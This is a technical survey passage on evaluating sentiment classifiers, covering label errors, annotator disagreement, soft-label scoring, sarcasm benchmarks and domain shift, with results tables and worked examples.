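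Direct evidence on how wrong labels affect rankings in sentiment tests is limited and mixed. Chong, Hong and Manning trained 40 versions of one encoder on IMDB reviews. The version that scored best on validation labels, 5% of which were deliberately wrong, was actually the tenth best. After they corrected the labels using their error detector, the top scorer was actually the fourth best. On Amazon reviews, however, they picked the best version using the uncorrected labels and the fifth best using the corrected ones, though the two differed by only 0.2 points in true accuracy.

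### Language models as proofreaders

Language models can now search for label errors without being trained on the dataset. Nahum and colleagues tried this on four datasets where the task is to decide whether a text is consistent with a source. They gave each text to GPT-4 and PaLM 2 with four differently worded prompts and averaged the probabilities. Whenever the combined answer differed from the reference label, two of the researchers judged the text without seeing the label or the models' answer, then discussed any cases they disagreed on. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident in an answer that differed from the label, the researchers agreed with that answer over two thirds of the time.

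After the corrections, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, moving it from third to first among nine models. An encoder fine-tuned on the original labels fell from second to eighth. Of the texts with corrected labels, 58% were consistent with their source, but the encoder classified only 36% as consistent, probably because it was trained on labels with the same errors.

GPT-4's gain is hard to interpret because its answers helped determine which labels the researchers checked. They kept any reference label that matched the combined answer of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, even if it was wrong. Each correction changed a label to the combined answer, so corrections could only raise the two models' combined score.

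Correcting only the labels that one model disagrees with can make equally accurate models score differently, even if every correction is right. Suppose that models X and Y each classify 950 of 1,000 texts correctly, that there are two possible labels, and that 40 of the reference labels are wrong. Each model answers 25 of the mislabelled texts correctly, and 15 of those texts are the same for both. Scored against the original labels, both models get 94.0%. The testers then check every label that differs from X's answer and correct the 25 that are wrong. X now scores 96.5%, which is above its true accuracy of 95%, while Y scores 94.5%.

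This is why Chong, Hong and Manning advise against using their own method to clean a benchmark for comparing different types of model. But the circularity doesn't explain all of the improvement Nahum and colleagues found. Llama 3 and two versions of Mistral weren't used to flag the labels, and their accuracy also rose, by three to six points. They may still share some of GPT-4's tendencies, since all of them are language models answering without task-specific training.

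Models also miss errors that people find. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two model judges overlooked almost all the label errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult images. Correcting only the labels that the judges rejected changed the best model's accuracy by just 0.4 points.

Testers can reduce the circularity by checking every label that differs from any compared model's answer, along with a random sample of the labels that all the models' answers match. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of many models' answers to flag suspicious labels in tests of knowledge and preference. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

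Known wrong labels can also help identify models that have learned a test's answers. In the same audit, one model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. That could be a sign of contamination or of tuning the model too closely to that benchmark. A tester could look for the same pattern on IMDB by comparing models on the few hundred reviews whose labels readers agreed should be reversed.

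## Does a text have one correct sentiment?

Careful readers rarely disagree about whether a text is positive or negative, but they disagree much more often about whether it is neutral and how strong the feeling is. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016), 12,214 English tweets each received labels from two annotators. The two labels differed on 32.5% of the tweets, but one was positive and the other negative on only 3.4%. Giving each text in a benchmark a single reference label means hiding or removing this disagreement, and the way this is done affects the scores.

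### Why two people label a text differently

Sometimes an annotator has made a mistake. Mozetič and colleagues collected labels for 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages, and one person labelled over 95% of the Spanish ones. When about 40,000 of these tweets appeared a second time, the annotator repeated the first label on only 58%. Mozetič and colleagues blame careless work and consider the labels useless for training.

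Careful people can disagree about a text's sentiment when their instructions are vague. If asked only for "the sentiment" of "Profit fell by 33% from the third quarter", one person might answer negative because the news is bad, and another neutral because the writer expresses no feeling. The Financial PhraseBank's instructions settle this by specifying an investor's view, while those for *NEPSEE*, the Nepali benchmark, specify the sentiment the writer expresses, not a judgement of the event.

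Even with clear instructions, people disagree about how much feeling a text can express and still count as neutral. One of the two annotators for *NEPSEE* labelled 1,934 sentences positive, and the other labelled 906 of those neutral.

Annotators can also disagree because they interpret a text differently, which a better definition of "neutral" would not resolve. *Public opinion evaluation on social media platforms* gives the example of a tweet about High Speed 2, a British railway project, that describes a £100bn scheme for slightly shorter journeys to London, "thereby solving Britain's biggest ever problem". One annotator could label the tweet positive because it mentions shorter journeys and a solved problem, while another could read it as sarcasm about the cost and label it negative.

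It is hard to tell which of these causes is behind a disagreement. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed asking the same people to label the text again later. If two people disagree but each gives the same answer two weeks later, they probably have different views of the text. If they also change their own answers, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult, or they were careless.

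Sixteen people twice labelled 50 texts from a sentiment dataset whose original annotators had disagreed, with two weeks between the rounds. Pairs of people agreed 63.6% of the time, and individuals agreed with their own earlier answers 69.2% of the time. Agreement was low by both measures on 46% of the texts. Only 10% of the texts received labels that were stable for each person but differed between people.

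That suggests that settled personal views caused little of the disagreement, at least on texts chosen because they were disputed. But Abercrombie and colleagues could not confirm their interpretation. Two experts judged whether each text was ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, and on the sentiment texts they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa 0.11). The experts' judgments also did not explain the measured agreement across the experiment's four tasks.

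### Keeping the disagreement or choosing one label

Plank, like Basile and colleagues, objects that a majority vote hides reasonable answers, and both also give practical reasons for keeping every annotator's label. Plank cites evidence that models trained only on texts with high agreement can perform worse. Plank also points out that accuracy checks only a model's top answer, not whether its confidence is reasonable. Basile and colleagues reject a 2009 proposal by Beigman Klebanov and Beigman to test models only on texts that people largely agree about. They consider it unnecessary because methods for scoring disputed texts already exist.

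The usual argument for giving each text a single label is that someone has to act on the label. For example, a company has to decide whether to treat a message as a complaint.

A record of the disagreement can still improve that decision. Suppose that 40% of readers would take a message as a complaint, and that ignoring a complaint costs the company three times as much as answering a message that needed no answer. The company should then answer any message that more than 25% of readers would take as a complaint, including this one. The majority label, "not a complaint", would lead the company to ignore it.

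The share of readers who choose each label also matters when the aim is to count texts. If 60% of readers called each of 1,000 tweets neutral and 40% called it positive, counting majority labels would give zero positive tweets, although a typical reader would label 400 positive. But for someone who needs one label per text and considers all kinds of mistakes equally bad, the majority label is the best choice, and accuracy against it is a sensible score.

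### How disagreement limits accuracy

If people agree with one another on only two thirds of tweets, a classifier's score of 90% is hard to interpret. Mozetič and colleagues proposed that agreement between annotators is roughly the highest score a classifier can reach. They had about 15% of their tweets labelled twice, by the same person or by two people, and compared the agreement with the results of classifiers trained on the labels. The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha, which here treats confusing positive with negative as a worse error than confusing either with neutral.

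| Tweets | Same person, same label | Two people, same label | Classifier matches label | Alpha, two people | Alpha, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.2% | 67.5% | 63.9% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Polish | 81.1% | 61.4% | 62.6% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Slovenian | 70.8% | 59.7% | 53.8% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| German | 81.4% | 49.7% | 61.0% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| About US shares | 92.9% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 0.44 | 0.48 |

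The Polish results fit the proposal well. The classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 labelled tweets, at an alpha close to the annotators'. The English classifier was still improving when the labelled tweets ran out.

However, the classifier did better than the supposed limit of annotator agreement on the German tweets and the tweets about shares. Mozetič and colleagues attribute the German result to the two main annotators differing greatly in consistency, and they don't trust agreement as a limit when alpha is below 0.4. For the tweets about shares, they note that few had been labelled twice. The annotators' alpha later rose to 0.48 with a larger sample.

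There is also a mathematical reason why a classifier can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that 60% of readers call a tweet neutral and 40% call it positive. Two readers chosen at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A model that always answers "neutral" agrees with a random reader 60% of the time.

With three labels, if pairs of annotators agree on a share A of the texts, the highest accuracy a model can reach against one randomly chosen annotator's labels is between A and (1 + √(6A − 2))/3. For the English tweets, that is between 67.5% and 81%. The maximum is 67.5% if readers are either unanimous or evenly split on each tweet, and 81% if they disagree to the same degree on every tweet.

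A model trained on particular people's labels can also learn their habits. Its accuracy is then limited by how consistent each person is, and putting 78.2% into the same formula gives a limit of 88%. A score of 90% against single annotators' labels on tweets like these would be a reason to check whether the model had memorised the labels or somebody had removed the difficult tweets. Neither limit applies when the reference is the majority vote of many readers, which a model could in principle match every time.

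### What the Nepali benchmark did with disagreement

When two annotators disagreed, Mozetič and colleagues merged their labels by rule. A neutral and a positive label became positive, while a positive and a negative label became neutral, a label neither annotator had chosen. *NEPSEE* (October 2026) shows what happens when a benchmark's makers remove some disagreements and accept others.

One dataset contains 5,614 sentences from tweets by nine Nepali politicians and two journalists. Two annotators labelled every sentence without seeing each other's answers, using a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, with "don't know" as a sixth option. Both chose a point on the scale for 4,943 sentences.

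The two annotators chose the same one of the five labels for only 49.5% of these sentences (Cohen's kappa 0.289), but they gave opposite polarity to just 2.4%. Most of the disagreement came from how they used the scale. One annotator labelled 29.5% of the sentences neutral and the other 45.0%. The first used "strongly positive" for 13.1% of the sentences, against 3.7% for the second.

The makers then dropped the 1,704 sentences on which the annotators' polarity differed. Only about 120 of these had one positive and one negative label. In the rest, one annotator had chosen neutral and the other had not, so the benchmark hardly tests the boundary between neutral and other sentences, which people find most difficult. After the makers removed 50 duplicates, 3,189 sentences remained, 479 of them in the test set.

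Dropping the sentences on which the two annotators disagreed made the test easier. On three classes, Claude Opus 5.5 and NepBERTa, an encoder trained on Nepali news, both had an accuracy of 89.1%. A model can match at most one of the two annotators on a dropped sentence, so its average accuracy against them on those sentences is at most 50%. If a model kept its 89.1% on the 3,239 agreed sentences (counting duplicates), its average accuracy with the 1,704 dropped sentences included would be at most (3,239 × 0.891 + 1,704 × 0.5)/4,943, or 76%.

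The annotators also disagreed about strength in 766 of the remaining sentences, for example when one chose "positive" and the other "strongly positive". The makers accept either label for these sentences. They also report a strict score, which uses only the 375 test sentences that both annotators gave the same label on the five-point scale.

| Model | Macro-F1, three classes | Macro-F1, five points, either label | Accuracy, five points, either label | Macro-F1, five points, strict |
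|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.896 | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.891 | 0.786 | 0.795 | 0.658 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.882 | 0.705 | 0.770 | 0.563 |
| NepBERTa (encoder) | 0.877 | 0.721 | 0.863 | 0.638 |
| IndicBERTv2 (encoder) | 0.867 | 0.734 | 0.859 | 0.640 |
| Nepali DeBERTa (encoder) | 0.858 | 0.704 | 0.842 | 0.608 |

With three sentiment classes, which remove disagreements about strength, Claude and NepBERTa are statistically tied. On the five-point scale, with either annotator's label accepted as correct, Claude's macro-F1 is 0.104 higher than that of IndicBERTv2, the best encoder on this measure, though the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.186.

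Claude's lead is similar in the strict score, so accepting two labels does not explain it. *NEPSEE* attributes the lead to the encoders' training data, which had only 14 sentences that both annotators called strongly negative and 43 that both called strongly positive. Such sentences were rare partly because the annotators seldom used the ends of the scale in the same way. The test set has 7 strongly negative and 11 strongly positive sentences. In the strict score, those 18 sentences out of 375 make up two of the five classes that macro-F1 averages. Claude and NepBERTa are still tied in accuracy.

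Further down the table, the order does depend on how disagreement is treated. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Nepali DeBERTa tie when either label counts as correct, but DeBERTa is 0.045 ahead on the strict score. That gap could be due to chance, since there are so few sentences at the extremes.

A technical setting affected the three-class result more than any of this did. By default, the software that prepares text for NepBERTa deletes many Nepali vowel signs. With that default, the encoder scored 0.793, and all three commercial language models would have appeared clearly better.

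### Scoring a text that readers split six to four

Ten readers gave the earlier tweet a soft label of 60% neutral and 40% positive. Testers can compare a model's probabilities with this label in several ways.

The most common way to compare a model's probabilities with readers' labels is cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q, where p is the share of readers who chose a label, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the labels. It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the readers' shares. If 60% of readers chose neutral and 40% chose positive, and the model gives these labels 80% and 20%, the cross-entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2), or 0.78.

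The best possible cross-entropy is 0.67 for this tweet but 0 for a tweet whose readers all agree, so an average over many texts depends partly on how divided the readers were. Cross-entropy is also infinite whenever a model gives zero probability to a label that any reader chose, which means a language model that returns just one label can't receive a usable score on a disputed text.

A simpler measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the two sets of percentages. It ignores the order of the labels, so probability wrongly placed on "negative" counts as much as probability wrongly placed on "neutral". The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account by measuring the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the probability one step along the scale counts as 1.

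| Model's probabilities (negative, neutral, positive) | Scored against the majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 60%, 40% | Correct | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0%, 80%, 20% | Correct | 0.78 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | Correct | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | Correct | Infinite | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | Wrong | Infinite | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | Wrong | Infinite | 2.0 | 1.4 |

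The second and third rows have the same Manhattan distance, but the third has twice the Wasserstein distance because a fifth of its probability is on "negative" and has to move two steps to reach "positive". The last two rows are both wrong by the majority label, but the Wasserstein distance is more than twice as large for calling the tweet negative as for calling it positive.

The order of the labels matters because people treat them as a scale. Mozetič and colleagues found that, across the datasets with reliable annotators, alpha was on average 18% higher when they counted a confusion between positive and negative as a larger disagreement than one involving neutral.

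Soft labels need more annotators than most datasets have. With ten annotators, a share of 60% has a standard error of about 15 points. With five, even a model that predicted the population's exact 60–40 split on a tweet like this would have an average Wasserstein distance of 0.17 from the annotators' labels, because five people are a small sample.

### A competition in predicting disagreement

The Learning with Disagreements competition has used soft labels since 2021. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Two of the four datasets concern sarcasm and irony, one tests whether two questions mean the same, and one tests logical inference, so none is a plain sentiment test. The organisers replaced cross-entropy with the Manhattan distance and, for datasets with a rating scale, the Wasserstein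 distance.

In one task, systems predicted what share of annotators chose each label. The overall winner was a language model given further training on more than 40 datasets with many disagreements. Its Manhattan distance on irony was 0.422. Because there were two labels, its estimate of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by 21 percentage points on average. Predicting the most frequent distribution in the training data for every text was off by 26 points.

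The other task, which proved harder, was to predict each annotator's answer, an approach that Basile and colleagues favour for subjective questions. On irony, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, against 31.6% for always giving the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that rule. Still, the three best systems in the first task produced their shares by predicting each annotator's answer and adding these up. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped a great deal, while age, gender and similar details made almost no difference.

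All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions about new people, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. A company would need such predictions to know how its customers will read a message.

### Do models' answers vary where readers disagree?

If a language model's answers varied more on texts that people disagree about, users could find those texts without paying ten annotators. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues tested this with 640,000 responses in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026). They took 2,000 Reddit comments with emotion labels and 2,000 sentences with numerical ratings of emotion, and gave each text 40 times to each of four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They varied the temperature so that the answers could differ.

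For each comment, they calculated the entropy of the readers' labels and of the model's answers. Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and rises as the answers spread out. The rank correlation between the two entropies was only 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset.

RoBERTa had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled comments of the same kind. Each comment also had only three to five annotators, so the human entropy is a rough measure, which lowers every correlation. The language models' distributions were far from the readers' even on comments with full agreement, so part of the problem was that the models chose different emotions from the readers. The models were also small, and the 28 emotion labels are much finer than polarity. On the numerical ratings, the models were considerably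 better at predicting how pleasant a sentence was, the dimension closest to polarity, than how exciting it was.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with each of three human coders in turn, using 14 annotation studies. It finds that the models disagreed with people mostly on the texts that people also disagreed about. Different models also disagreed with one another far more on those texts than on others.

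The two findings can both be right. Inoshita and colleagues measured how much one model's repeated answers vary, whereas the second result concerns disagreement between models. Two models can disagree about a tweet even if each gives the same answer every time. Comparing several models may therefore be a better way to find disputed texts than asking one model repeatedly.

Training a model to reason does not necessarily help it predict how annotators will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 set-ups on three tasks. Models trained on human preferences predicted disagreement better when prompted to reason step by step, but models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers became worse at it. This may be because rewarding a single right answer discourages a model from considering several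 readings.

A developer with access to individual annotators' labels can train a model to report the disagreement directly. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had models label Reddit comments as positive or negative, with a reason and a confidence score. The comments came from the same collection that Inoshita and colleagues used. The table shows accuracy against the majority label. It also shows the average gap between the probability that the model's confidence implies for each label and the share of annotators who chose that label.

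| Training | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, gap in points | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 76.9% | 23.5 | 75.7% | 22.1 |
| Majority labels only | 82.6% | 24.6 | 83.6% | 18.8 |
| Labels, reasons and annotator agreement | 82.4% | 15.6 | 81.7% | 13.6 |
| Full method, with rewards for matching the annotators' shares | 83.8% | 14.7 | 85.2% | 13.0 |

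Training on majority labels made Qwen more accurate but did not bring its confidence closer to the share of annotators who chose a label. Adding the annotators' agreement to the training data reduced that gap by more than a third. The test set had only 519 comments, so the differences in accuracy between the three trained versions could be due to chance, but there is no sign that including disagreement in the training data made the model's labels worse.

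This gives a user the single label needed for a decision and a warning when readers are likely to disagree. The warning is less reliable on a different task. Lu and colleagues took the Qwen model trained on these comments and tested it on a sarcasm dataset, where the gap was 30 points, about twice as large as for a version trained on sarcasm.

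## Sarcasm: whose reading counts as correct?

Sarcasm can make a text mean the opposite of what its words suggest. Song and colleagues give the example "Sure, I just love getting stuck in traffic for hours", in which "love" expresses a complaint. A model that misses the sarcasm will probably label the sentence positive.

Not all sarcasm has this effect. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) reproduces a tweet in which someone asks a company whether all its drivers take a course on how to tailgate. The tweet is a complaint whether or not the reader notices the sarcasm. According to *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), Sarcasm Corpus V2, a collection of posts from online debates, also includes exaggerations and rhetorical questions. Many of its sarcastic posts contain angry words, so even a literal reading would often give the right sentiment.

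Sometimes the clue to sarcasm is outside the text. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) quotes a reply, "How old are you?", that most annotators judged ironic. It looks like an ordinary question until you read the post it answers, in which the writer recalls a time when a few small coins could last a person a day.

### What a rare failure does to an average

The share of sarcastic texts varies widely between sources. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments in Australian, British and Indian English. Depending on the country, their annotators marked 0% to 7% of the reviews and 13% to 42% of the Reddit comments as sarcastic.

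Suppose a test set has 1,000 reviews, of which 30 are sarcastic complaints worded as praise. A model that labels 95% of the other reviews correctly but misreads all 30 sarcastic ones has an overall accuracy of 92.2%. That is less than three points below the 95% it would have scored if it handled sarcasm as well as everything else.

The 30 errors are also all negative reviews labeled as positive. If 250 of the 1,000 reviews are negative, the model has mislabeled 12% of them. On a forum where 42% of comments were sarcastic in this way, the same model would score 55%.

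An ordinary benchmark has too few sarcastic texts to measure this weakness. If 3% of the 872 validation sentences in SST-2 were sarcastic, there would be 26 of them, and the score of a model that got half of them right would have a margin of error of about 19 points. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 385 sarcastic texts, or almost 13,000 texts in all at the same rate. Researchers therefore test sarcasm on separate datasets, where it is usually much more common.

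### Hashtags, readers and authors

The easiest way to label sarcasm is to collect tweets that contain a hashtag such as #sarcasm, delete the hashtag and count the tweets as sarcastic. Reddit users mark sarcasm with "/s", and *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (2017) used these tags to gather more than a million sarcastic statements. Oprea and Magdy point out that the hashtag method would count "#sarcasm annoys me!" as sarcastic. It also treats untagged sarcasm as sincere, and none of the tweets in their own dataset had one of the usual tags.

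Another method is to ask outside readers. For a 2013 dataset, researchers collected 1,600 tweets with a sarcasm hashtag and 1,600 without, removed the hashtags and had people judge whether each tweet was sarcastic. Among the 1,832 tweets that Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve, the readers had judged 58% of the tagged ones not sarcastic. People may add the hashtag because their words alone don't reveal the sarcasm, in which case deleting it removes the only clue.

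For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy asked people to label their own tweets. Each participant supplied one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic past tweets, explained why the first was sarcastic and rewrote it to say the same thing literally. The participant's label was not always enough, because a linguist then rejected tweets whose explanations were unclear or unjustified. After all the checks, 777 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets remained, along with 3,707 of the 3,708 others.

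The SemEval-2022 Task 6 competition also used authors' labels and rewordings. *IISERB Brains at SemEval 2022 Task 6* (2022), by one of the competing teams, describes the English data as 3,468 tweets, 867 of them sarcastic.

### How far readers agree with authors

Oprea and Magdy also had three readers label test tweets from *iSarcasm*. The table compares the readers' majority vote with the author's label.

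| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the tweets that their authors meant as sarcastic, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were not meant that way. Cohen's kappa between readers and authors was 0.51. Pairs of readers agreed with each other even less, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.39.

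Measured against the authors' labels, the readers' majority vote has an F1 score of 0.62 for the sarcastic class. A model that matched that vote on every tweet would therefore have a perfect score against the readers' labels but only 0.62 against the authors'. The best model that Oprea and Magdy tried scored 0.36 on *iSarcasm*, although the same design scored 0.87 on tweets labelled by hashtag.

F1 depends partly on how common the class is, so the drop alone doesn't show that authors' labels are much harder to predict. Calling every tweet sarcastic would score 0.67 on a dataset that is half sarcastic and 0.32 on the tweets in the table, where the best model scored only slightly higher.

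A fairer comparison uses the same texts, labelled by both their writers and outside observers. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, asked people to respond to imagined situations, such as a friend giving them a watering can when they own no plants. The writers then rated the sarcasm in their own responses from 1 to 6, and four to six other people rated each response. If ratings of 4 or more count as sarcastic, 31% of the 7,040 responses were sarcastic by the writers' labels and 34% by the observers'.

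Jang and Frassinelli then fine-tuned three encoders on balanced samples of the responses. Each encoder's F-score was 0.03 to 0.05 higher when it was trained and tested on observers' labels (0.69 to 0.73) than on writers' labels (0.65 to 0.68). Some of that difference may arise because several observers' ratings are more reliable than one writer's. The choice of labels therefore affects scores, but far less than the fall from 0.87 to 0.36 suggests.

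Some newer datasets keep every annotator's label. EPIC contains 3,000 pairs of posts and replies from five English-speaking countries, with a median of five labels per pair, according to *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025). *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed about irony in 66% of EPIC's items. MultiPICo, the irony dataset in the competition on predicting disagreement, has 18,778 pairs in nine languages and 94,342 labels.

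The same competition, described by Leonardelli and colleagues, included the observers' ratings from Jang and Frassinelli's dataset. The winning language model's predictions of each observer's rating were off by an average of about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with about 1.2 points for always predicting the most common rating.

### Did language models lose to encoders in 2024?

In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models on six sarcasm datasets and compared them with fine-tuned encoders. They prompted the language models with no examples, with two labelled examples similar to the test text, and with examples of step-by-step reasoning. They concluded that the language models did worse than the encoders overall and that GPT-4 was the best language model. Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4's average F1 from 0.68 to 0.65.

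With two examples, GPT-4 scored 0.80 on one set of debate posts, against 0.70 for the encoder RoBERTa. On another set, it scored 0.77 and RoBERTa 0.81. Of these three datasets, it trailed RoBERTa most on the author-labelled tweets from SemEval-2022, where it scored 0.52 and RoBERTa 0.64.

The GPT-4 and RoBERTa scores on the author-labelled tweets don't seem to measure the same thing. The published percentages imply that 38 of the 299 test tweets were sarcastic. GPT-4 found 34 of those and wrongly flagged 58 others, which gives an F1 of 0.52 for the sarcastic class. RoBERTa's reported precision of 66.4% and recall of 57.5% can't be for that class, because they would imply an accuracy of about 91%, not the reported 78.9%.

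RoBERTa's figures may be averages over both classes. If so, its score of 0.64 is comparable to GPT-4's macro-F1, which works out at 0.70. The two models' accuracies were almost equal, at 79.3% and 78.9%, and both were lower than the 87% a program would have scored by never answering "sarcastic".

GPT-4's main error on these tweets was to label a tweet sarcastic when its author said it was not. In an extreme case, Llama 3 8B, given no examples, found every sarcastic tweet but had an accuracy of 13.4%, so it must have labeled nearly all the tweets sarcastic.

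Some of the reference labels are also doubtful. The tweet "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" is labelled "non-sarcastic", but GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all answered "sarcastic". Zhang, Zou and colleagues suggest that the models relied too much on the phrase "I just love", but many human readers would probably give the same answer. Another tweet, labelled "sarcastic", describes being half Spanish and unable to speak Spanish as "honestly so disappointing". GPT-4 took it literally, and nothing in the wording shows that this was a mistake. The tweet is negative on either reading.

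The prompt asked whether the text "expresses sarcasm" but didn't specify whether to judge by the author's intention or a reader's impression. The sarcasm prompts in *BESSTIE* and in *Small Wins Big* (2026), which tests four open models on mixed Hindi and English, don't specify this either.

### Are language models still poor at sarcasm?

Song and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was roughly as good as people at judging sentiment but had trouble with sarcasm. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes large language models as the state of the art in sarcasm detection, but sensitive to prompt wording and weak on cultural nuance. The two descriptions are compatible, since the best available method can still make many mistakes.

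A model can score low on sarcastic complaints for several reasons. It may fail to detect the sarcasm, detect it but still label the complaint positive, or give an answer that careful readers would accept but that differs from the reference label. To tell these apart, a tester would need to ask the model about both sarcasm and sentiment for each text, and have several new readers answer the same questions.

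*BESSTIE* labels texts for both sentiment and sarcasm. On the Reddit comments, the nine fine-tuned models had an average F-score of 0.75 for sentiment and 0.59 for sarcasm. Mistral had the highest sentiment score, 0.84, and scored 0.68 for sarcasm. Annotators also agreed less about sarcasm. In a check of 50 texts from each variety of English, kappa between two annotators was 0.61 to 0.79 for sentiment and 0.47 to 0.63 for sarcasm. Less reliable labels may therefore explain part of the gap between the models' sentiment and sarcasm scores.

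The sentiment scores in *BESSTIE* were not lower where sarcasm was more common.

| Reddit comments | Share sarcastic | Average F-score, sentiment | Average F-score, sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian English | 42% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| British English | 22% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Indian English | 13% | 0.69 | 0.56 |

If missed sarcasm were the main cause of wrong sentiment labels, the Australian comments should have had the lowest sentiment score. But the three groups differ in other ways, and most of the comments were negative, so a fine-tuned model could label many sarcastic ones correctly without detecting the sarcasm. Srirag and colleagues report the two tasks separately, but sentiment accuracy on the sarcastic comments alone would show more directly whether sarcasm caused the errors.

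Missing context seems to explain few of the mistakes in *BESSTIE*. Srirag and colleagues examined 213 of Mistral's errors on the two tasks and marked only 14 as needing more context, compared with 76 that contained local slang. In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) found that models explaining sarcastic texts made fewer errors from missing context when they could look up outside information.

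The strongest recent evidence of a real weakness with sarcasm comes from *CEI*, a benchmark of 300 scenarios published in March 2026. Seven language models had to choose which of eight emotions a speaker felt. The best model was right 25% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, and the benchmark reports human majority agreement of 54%. Among the kinds of indirect speech tested, people agreed most on sarcasm and models did worst on it, so doubtful labels are unlikely to explain why the models did worse on sarcasm than on the other kinds.

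Even so, people's agreement on the sarcastic scenarios was low (kappa 0.25), and a model can choose the wrong emotion but still get the polarity right, as when it mistakes anger for disgust and labels the text negative. *CEI* supports the view that models often misjudge what a sarcastic speaker feels, but it doesn't measure how often this reverses a sentiment label. It also doesn't cover models released since March 2026.

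Disputed labels and the rarity of sarcasm explain the low scores on author-labelled tweets at least as well as poor detection does. None of these experiments measures how often a model recognises sarcasm but still gets the sentiment wrong.

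## Does a score carry over to other kinds of text, later years and other languages?

A score often doesn't carry over, and how different the texts look is a poor predictor of how much the score will change. Researchers call this problem domain shift, meaning that the texts or labelling rules in a test differ from those in actual use. A new dataset usually has not only new texts but also a different share of texts in each class and different labelling rules. A change in the class mix or the rules can move a score by several points even if the model recognises sentiment in the new texts just as well as in the old ones.

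### When only the class mix changes

Suppose a model labels 90% of positive texts and 80% of negative texts correctly. If four in five texts are positive, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80%, or 88%. If four in five are negative, the same model's accuracy is 82%. Macro-F1 also falls, from 0.83 to 0.77, but balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two percentages, stays at 85%.

The mix of positive and negative texts matters even more to someone counting complaints. This model would label 24% of the texts negative when the true share is 20%, and 66% when the true share is 80%. Someone who knows how often the model labels negative texts negative, and how often it labels positive texts negative, can correct the error. Here those rates are 80% and 10%, so the true share is the observed share minus 10 points, divided by 0.7, the difference between the rates. An observed share of 66% gives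 a true share of 80%.

Real datasets vary more than this. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (Alfayez and Binkhonain, 2026) uses seven sets of comments by programmers and app users. The table lists five of them. Its last column shows the accuracy of an imaginary model that gets 90% of positive texts, 90% of negative texts and 60% of neutral texts right in every set.

| Dataset | Texts | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Accuracy of the same model |
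|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about programming interfaces | 4,522 | 20% | 69% | 11% | 69% |
| GitHub comments | 7,122 | 28% | 42% | 29% | 77% |
| Stack Overflow posts | 4,423 | 35% | 38% | 27% | 79% |
| Google Play reviews | 341 | 55% | 7% | 38% | 88% |
| Jira comments | 926 | 31% | none | 69% | 90% |

A user can apply the same arithmetic to predict a model's score on their own texts, if the benchmark's makers publish the share of each class that the model got right. The prediction fails when the user's texts in a class are easier or harder than the benchmark's.

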